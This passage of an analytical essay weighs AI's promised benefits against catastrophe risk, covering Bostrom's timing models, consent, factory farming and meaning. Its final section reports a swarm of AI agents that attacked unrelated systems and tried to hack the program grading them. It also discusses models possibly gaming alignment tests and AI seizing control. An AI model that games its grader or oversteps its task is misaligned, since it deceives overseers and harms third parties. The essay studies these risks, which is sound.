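value of common-sense utopia = (1 − *c*) × 0.8 + *c* × 0.0001

The result stays above 0.5, and the future counts as mostly great, as long as *c* is below about 0.375. This method assumes the two views have equal stakes, which Forethought thinks gives too little influence to the view without a limit. Limited views can also be demanding, because some of them count good and bad things separately. On those views, a single star system full of suffering, among the 10²² stars within reach, could be enough to keep the future from being mostly great.

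Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome post-AGI?* tests a reader's view with a choice between two options. The first is a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The second is a 10 percent chance of the best possible future and a 90 percent chance that humanity dies out within a few hundred years. Anyone who prefers the first option thinks that common-sense utopia has more than a tenth of the greatest possible value. The paper's two authors share that intuition but believe it is mistaken.

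Amodei's forecast does not need to pass this test, because the cures, prosperity and longer lives he promised are improvements on today. *No Easy Eutopia* gives no reason to doubt that people would enjoy them. The paper's argument matters for anyone who calls the outcome close to ideal. Its comparison with the present also matters for Amodei, because if animals count, a world with twice as much factory farming might be no better than today's.

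Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes a standard between these two, which is to aim for a society that is on track for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. Abundance alone would not guarantee such a society. Besides being rich, it would be safe from catastrophe, keep its options open, come to accept better arguments over time and make these arrangements hard for anyone to overturn. An observer in 2040 could check much of this, for example by asking whether people can still reverse the big decisions of the previous ten years.

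### Farmed animals as a test

Factory farming is a good test of whether wealth and intelligence correct a moral error, because the animals cannot bargain and most people benefit a little from it. *What could AI mean for animals?* describes optimists as expecting advanced AI to make factory farming "an archaic relic of the past". Pessimists fear that AI will lock in current practices.

In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, Dickens (2026) sees no plausible future in which AI transforms the world and factory farming persists. He thinks superintelligence would change politics and society as thoroughly as it would change technology, so it makes little sense to assume that today's farm lobbies and food laws would survive. Others add that digital minds don't eat, and that nobody would ship cows to Mars when there are far more efficient ways to make food.

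*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* argues the opposite. It gives an 80 percent chance that transformative AI would lead to workable *cultivated meat*, which factories grow from animal cells. If that happens, it gives a 40 percent chance that this or another animal-free method would supply most meat, so the chance of both is 32 percent. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the second figure at 70 percent, which raises the combined chance to 56 percent.

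The low figure is based on prices. The robots and better biology that would make cultivated meat cheap would also make ordinary meat cheap. If a year's supply costs $10 from animals and $10.25 from a factory, rich people will eat what they prefer, and only 13 percent of consumers today say they would prefer cultivated meat. Laws may also limit cultivated meat. Italy banned it in 2023 and Florida in 2024, before it could compete on price.

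Factory farming would not end even if most meat were cultivated. If cultivated meat supplied 60 percent of all meat but people ate twice as much meat as now, the number of farm animals would fall by only a fifth.

Much of this dispute is about whether humans will still run things. The 32 percent estimate applies only if "humans as we know them" continue to exist, while many people who work on AI safety expect digital or heavily altered minds to dominate even if all goes well. Suppose someone accepts the other 68 percent as the chance that factory farms survive among ordinary humans, and thinks the farms would otherwise disappear. To be 99 percent sure that factory farms will end, that person must give ordinary humans less than a 1.5 percent chance of remaining in charge of their food. That looks too confident for a world ten years after powerful AI arrives.

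In *AGI & Animals*, Tremlett (2026) asked members of an online forum on effective giving whether AI that goes well for humans will also go well for animals. Votes were widely spread, with slightly more against. Forecaster Peter Wildeford answered that the question has two meanings. He said a rich, space-faring society would probably have less use for factory farms, but the work that makes AI safe for humans does not by itself make it care about animals. Other participants pointed out that most animals are wild. AI might find ways to reduce their suffering from hunger and disease, or people might spread that suffering by planting ecosystems on other planets.

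Wealth could also improve how farm animals are treated, because decent treatment would cost a tiny share of anyone's income. But people already refuse many improvements that would cost them almost nothing. The optimists' case would be stronger if sales of meat substitutes rose quickly once they matched meat on price and taste, or if governments repealed bans on substitutes instead of adding new ones. If neither happens in the first years of powerful AI, forecasters should not expect wealth alone to solve the problem.

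### Meaning without necessary work

People could have everything they need and still not be needed by anyone. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life a purpose in a "solved world", where superintelligence has gone well and human effort serves no practical end. According to Chace's review, Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people have no jobs, from deep redundancy, in which even their leisure has lost its practical point. Nobody would have to exercise if tiny machines could keep the body fit during sleep, or study if a computer could write knowledge into the brain. The Independent quotes a more uncomfortable example, that parents might slightly harm their children by raising them themselves because an AI could do it better.

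*Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes Amodei's argument that a task can keep its meaning even when an AI would do it better. Almost everyone is already outdone by somebody at whatever they do, and few people mind. They also enjoy many things with no economic value. Chess supports his view, since millions of people still play even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s.

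This is a good answer to shallow redundancy, and there is some evidence for it. In a 2014 study, the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they retired. Their days had hardly changed, but nobody expected them to work any more. Much of the misery of unemployment may therefore come from failing to meet an expectation that would disappear if nobody had a job.

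The answer is weaker for people who want to be useful. A doctor may enjoy medicine because patients would suffer without her, and a hobby can't replace that. Agatonović (2025) objects to Bostrom's vision on similar grounds, arguing that work has traditionally been a way for people to develop and express themselves. Retired people also live in a world that still needs human help, and they often provide it themselves by looking after grandchildren or sick friends.

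Bostrom thinks a solved world could still offer five things: pleasure, rich experience, activities worth doing for their own sake, goals that people set themselves, and ties to other people and traditions. These ties may be the best reply to his own example about parents. A child may want her father at her birthday party because he is her father, so even a better substitute couldn't replace him. But this gives a purpose only to people who have such ties, so loneliness might threaten meaning more than idleness does.

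Chace doubts that a solved world will ever come, because every solved problem has so far revealed new ones. That may well be true, but new problems will help less if AI is also better at solving them. Mathematicians are already close to finding out how much less, since some of them spent years on conjectures that AI proved in 2026. If talented students keep choosing mathematics, and enjoy understanding proofs that they were not needed to find, that will be stronger evidence for Amodei's answer than chess is.

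## How to weigh faster benefits against the risk of catastrophe

The main reason people give for accepting danger to get advanced AI sooner is that they expect it to bring benefits quickly. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI would soon prevent most of these deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of deaths that could have been prevented, and even a serious risk of disaster might be worth taking. The case for taking that risk is much weaker if the benefits will be small or take decades. The forecast therefore matters to everyone who would share the risk, including people who don't expect to benefit from a cure.

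### Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates how much risk would be worth taking. The paper surprised many readers because Bostrom has spent much of his career warning that AI could wipe out humanity. He still thinks it could, but he compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. The surgery may kill her, but without it she will die soon anyway, and if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

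The paper adopts the *person-affecting view*, which holds that only what happens to particular people matters morally, in this case people alive now. On this view, the loss from human extinction would be the years of life those people would otherwise have had. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view, which also counts possible future generations, for later work.

In his simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence today or never does. Without it, the average living person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if:

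(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. The threshold is so high because the prize is 35 times as large as the stake, so a gambler would come out ahead on average by winning more than one time in 35.

### How long to wait for safer AI

In reality, people can also launch later. Safety researchers may make AI less dangerous if they have more time, but other people die while they work. Bostrom's next model weighs one against the other. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of a launch today is *p*₀, and research reduces it at a continuous rate *r*. If people launch after *t* years, their expected remaining life is:

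*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the life they can expect afterwards, multiplied by the chance that they are still alive and that the launch succeeds. *E* is highest if people launch as soon as the risk has fallen to:

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, *r* is 0.105 and *p*\* is about 19 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, another year of research removes five percentage points of risk, which outweighs the 2.5 percent chance of dying during the wait. At a risk of 10 percent, it removes only one point, so waiting does more harm than good. The table shows the best delays by this formula.

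| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Very fast research finishes early, while people have little reason to wait for very slow research. The slow case explains the odd result in the second column, where people should accept a 50 percent risk of extinction today because next year's risk would be almost as high.

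Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. He discounts future years by 3 percent annually, because many people care less about benefits the later they come. A year a century from now counts for only about 5 percent as much as a year today, which makes the 1,400 years far less attractive. He also lets life after a successful launch be twice as good as life now, which makes people more impatient. Finally, he accounts for extra years adding less and less value, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even with a small bonus for winning. Using estimates from health economics, he raises the total value of a life to the power of 0.74, so that twice as much life counts for only 1.67 times as much.

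The next table applies these changes one after another, with research cutting the risk by 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Best delay if the risk today is 20% | Best delay if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic timing model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% | 2.6 years | 11 years |
| Life twice as good after the launch | none | 6.7 years |
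| Extra years worth less and less | about 1 year | 8.4 years |

The delays shift by a few years either way, but none becomes very long. Bostrom finds the same in most of his models. Long delays are best only if the risk is very high and research reduces it at a moderate pace.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far, safety research has progressed at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after companies build AGI (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) and before they deploy it widely. Until then, researchers have to guess what the dangerous system will be like. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years as the easy problems run out.

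Suppose the risk is 20 percent when AGI first becomes possible, and researchers then reduce it at a yearly rate of 90 percent for three months, 50 percent for the following year and 10 percent after that. By the launch rule above, people should launch after the first 15 months, when the risk is 5.6 percent. If researchers had instead worked for 15 months before anyone had such a system, reducing the risk by 10 percent a year, it would have fallen only to 17.5 percent.

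This is how Bostrom arrives at his motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that developers should reach AGI quickly, because the years before it add little safety, and then be ready to pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. In many of his scenarios, the best option is to speed up AGI's arrival.

The length of the pause should depend on what researchers find. In another version of the model, an AI system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its risk. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a risk of 5 or 80 percent. If it passes two tests, the chance that it is the safer kind rises from 50 to 96 percent. If the two possible risks were 10 and 20 percent, the same results would raise that chance only to 56 percent. Such tests can stop a very dangerous launch, but they are much less useful for catching a less dangerous one. They also help only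 if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Bostrom worries that a badly designed pause could do harm. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, or drive development into military programmes and less careful countries. If chips and methods kept improving in the meantime, progress could be explosive once the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He is most comfortable with a leading company pausing for safety work while it is ahead, because that pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he thinks the leader is at most a few months ahead, which is too short for even the 15 months in the example.

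In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument about when extra time is valuable. He thinks that slowing down in 2023 to study AI's dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Unlike Bostrom, he wants to slow down before powerful AI arrives. The disagreement may be small, since Amodei expects powerful AI soon and so may think we have already reached the point at which Bostrom would slow down.

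In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a complete stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable. He also objected to treating the risk as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because it depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. This is a useful correction to the formula, since Bostrom's basic model assumes that risk falls simply because time passes. A year's delay doesn't make AI safer if companies use the time for other things.

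### What if the medical benefits are smaller or later?

Bostrom's 97 percent figure assumes that medicine almost abolishes ageing. He also considers a case where success adds only 20 years, so people can expect 60 more years instead of 40. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

He also models the death rate as falling on the day of the launch. Yet he doubts that AI just short of AGI would quickly save many lives, because new treatments must pass trials and then reach billions of people. Treatments designed by a superintelligence would probably face the same delays. The table therefore adds cases in which the death rate stays at 2.5 percent for 20 years after a successful launch before falling.

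| What success brings | Highest acceptable risk without discounting | Highest acceptable risk with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate for a 1,400-year life, at once | 97% | 44% |
| Death rate for a 1,400-year life, after 20 years | 95% | 21% |
| Death rate for a 60-year life, at once | 33% | 15% |
| Death rate for a 60-year life, after 20 years | 23% | 6% |

Without discounting, the size of the medical success matters far more than its speed, and a 20-year delay hardly matters as long as the survivors gain more than a thousand years each. For anyone who discounts the future, both size and speed matter, and the answer can drop from 44 percent to 6 percent. If, besides the health gains, life became twice as good at once, the 15 percent in the third row would rise to 58 percent.

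Smaller benefits also justify longer waits. If research cut the risk by 10 percent a year and there were no discounting, people who expected only 20 extra years should wait until the risk fell to 6 percent, compared with 19 percent in the original model. If the risk today were 20 percent, the best delay would be 11 years instead of eight months.

The timing model also puts far too many deaths in the next few years. Its annual death rate of 2.5 percent gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that about 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people will die in the coming year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. The real death rate is about 0.75 percent, because most people are not old. With that rate in the formula and the full 1,400 years as the benefit, people should again wait until the risk falls to about 6 percent, which would take about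 11 years starting from 20 percent. The case for launching within months is therefore much weaker, even for someone who accepts the rest of the model.

Critics also object that "superintelligence or stagnation" is a false choice, because people might live much longer even without superintelligence. Suppose ordinary researchers with weaker AI could develop the same life-extending medicine 30 years later. Without discounting, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe would fall from 97 to 51 percent. If they took only ten years longer, it would fall to 21 percent.

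Bostrom considers this possibility. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to postpone AGI by 50 years, because fewer people would die during that wait than during a ten-year wait at today's death rates. He also tries a version in which the death rate falls to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI becomes possible. With 3 percent discounting, the best pauses lengthen only moderately, but with 1.5 percent they can become very long if the risk remains high. He doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is, so it doesn't affect his main results. He has told critics that progress on longevity would be a reason to wait longer, but that it has been slow so far.

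Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, need not be superintelligent. If his medical forecast is right and such AI could cure most diseases within a decade, people would have less reason to gamble on something stronger. Someone who expects enormous medical gains therefore has reason to build AI that can deliver them, and then to pause and assess the risks before going further.

### Future generations and consent

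These results depend heavily on the person-affecting view. Suppose instead that a year of a future person's life counts as much as a year of anyone else's, and that humanity would survive at its present size for another *N* years after everyone now alive has died. Launching immediately is then better than never launching only if the risk is below 1,360/(1,400 + *N*). This threshold is 12 percent if *N* is 10,000 and 0.14 percent if *N* is a million.

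The calculation assumes that humanity would last equally long without superintelligence, which makes waiting look better than it is if AI could prevent other disasters. Bostrom cites an argument by the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening the period in which people can build doomsday weapons but are too poor to spend much on safety. But Bostrom's earlier work showed that very long delays can be right on the impersonal view if they make extinction less likely.

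In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction of Bostrom's paper to living people a kind of deniability clause. If the paper's conclusions appal someone, Bostrom can answer that he has only worked out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks a writer must take responsibility for which view he works out first, particularly if there turns out to be no future in which to examine the other.

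He also doubts that the model describes what living people want. Many of them care about future generations, and about more than how long and pleasant their own lives are. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and would think the question was crazy. Respecting their wishes would require at least the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. The omission is inconsistent with the surgery comparison, since a surgeon is supposed to get the patient's consent.

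Bostrom has responded to such criticism by saying that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views, and that philosophers make progress by studying one part at a time. He adds that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but someone can care less about future people and still care whether there are any. The paper states that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

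Consent matters all the more because people's interests differ, as Bostrom acknowledges. Under the launch rule, an 80-year-old with a 5 percent chance of dying in the coming year should accept a risk of catastrophe of about 32 percent if research is cutting that risk by 10 percent a year. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the launch is supposed to bring. Leaving aside any improvement in quality of life, she should prefer to wait as long as the risk keeps falling and she stays young. Bostrom argues that a society that prioritizes the worst off should launch earlier, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. That decision would also impose the risk on the 20-year-old.

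### Growth, extinction and weak links

Bostrom's argument is about health, but Charles Jones considered a similar question about wealth in his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*. He asked how long a society should use AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary of the paper, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

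A simple version shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. People can stop using it at any time and keep the standard of living they have reached. At the start, a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. Another year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption but brings a 1 percent chance of losing everything, so people should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

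If a 10 percent rise in consumption always feels equally good, people should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have run a 33 percent risk of extinction. If a 10 percent rise matters only half as much to someone twice as rich, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a risk of about 4 percent. Economists have good reasons to consider both assumptions, so we cannot use the model to settle how much risk is worth taking for growth.

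The tolerable risk of catastrophe is much larger if AI also reduces mortality, because people who are already rich may gain little from more wealth but can still benefit from living longer. So people who would take a large risk with everyone's lives need to believe either that AI will bring rapid medical progress or that extra wealth will stay nearly as valuable to people as it is now.

Charles Jones also points out that the weak links that slow the benefits of AI may speed up its harms. Improving a single essential task adds little to total output, but disrupting it can be disastrous. Suppose an economy depends equally on ten tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Unlimited output of one task raises total output by 11 percent. Cutting that task's output to a tenth of its normal level lowers total output by 47 percent.

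Jones gives the example of someone using AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The attacker wouldn't need to wait for clinical trials, retrain a workforce or persuade a cautious hospital, so the harm could arrive years before most of the benefits, even if the same AI produced both. But attackers face obstacles too. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and get laboratory work right. Banks and hospitals can also keep backups, and Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against other AI. The possibility that harm will come first is a reason to spend heavily on defence early, and to doubt that the wait for the benefits will be peaceful.

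### What is known about the risk

The results of Bostrom's models depend on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled method for testing whether more powerful AI would try to seize control. Companies report how their AI models score on tests of alignment (how closely a model's aims match its developers' intentions), but training may only have taught the models to do well on such tests.

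Experts' estimates are correspondingly loose. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI. He suggested 10 percent as a reasonable figure to give governments for the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, but has also said he actually thinks the existential threat is above 50 percent. In the table of medical benefits with 3 percent discounting, a 10 percent risk would be acceptable in three of the four cases and a 50 percent risk in none.

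There is better evidence about the models that exist now. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, blog post, 2026). Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, reviewed that part of the report in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

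The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but asked only for minor changes and removed nothing. METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It added that they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

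A low risk from limited models is weak evidence about *x*, the risk of launching superintelligence. If the models are safe mainly because they can't do much damage, the risk will rise as they improve unless safeguards improve too. Amodei's main example is an incident this summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt. In September he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. A new cancer drug would not reach its first patient in that time, even in the fast case.
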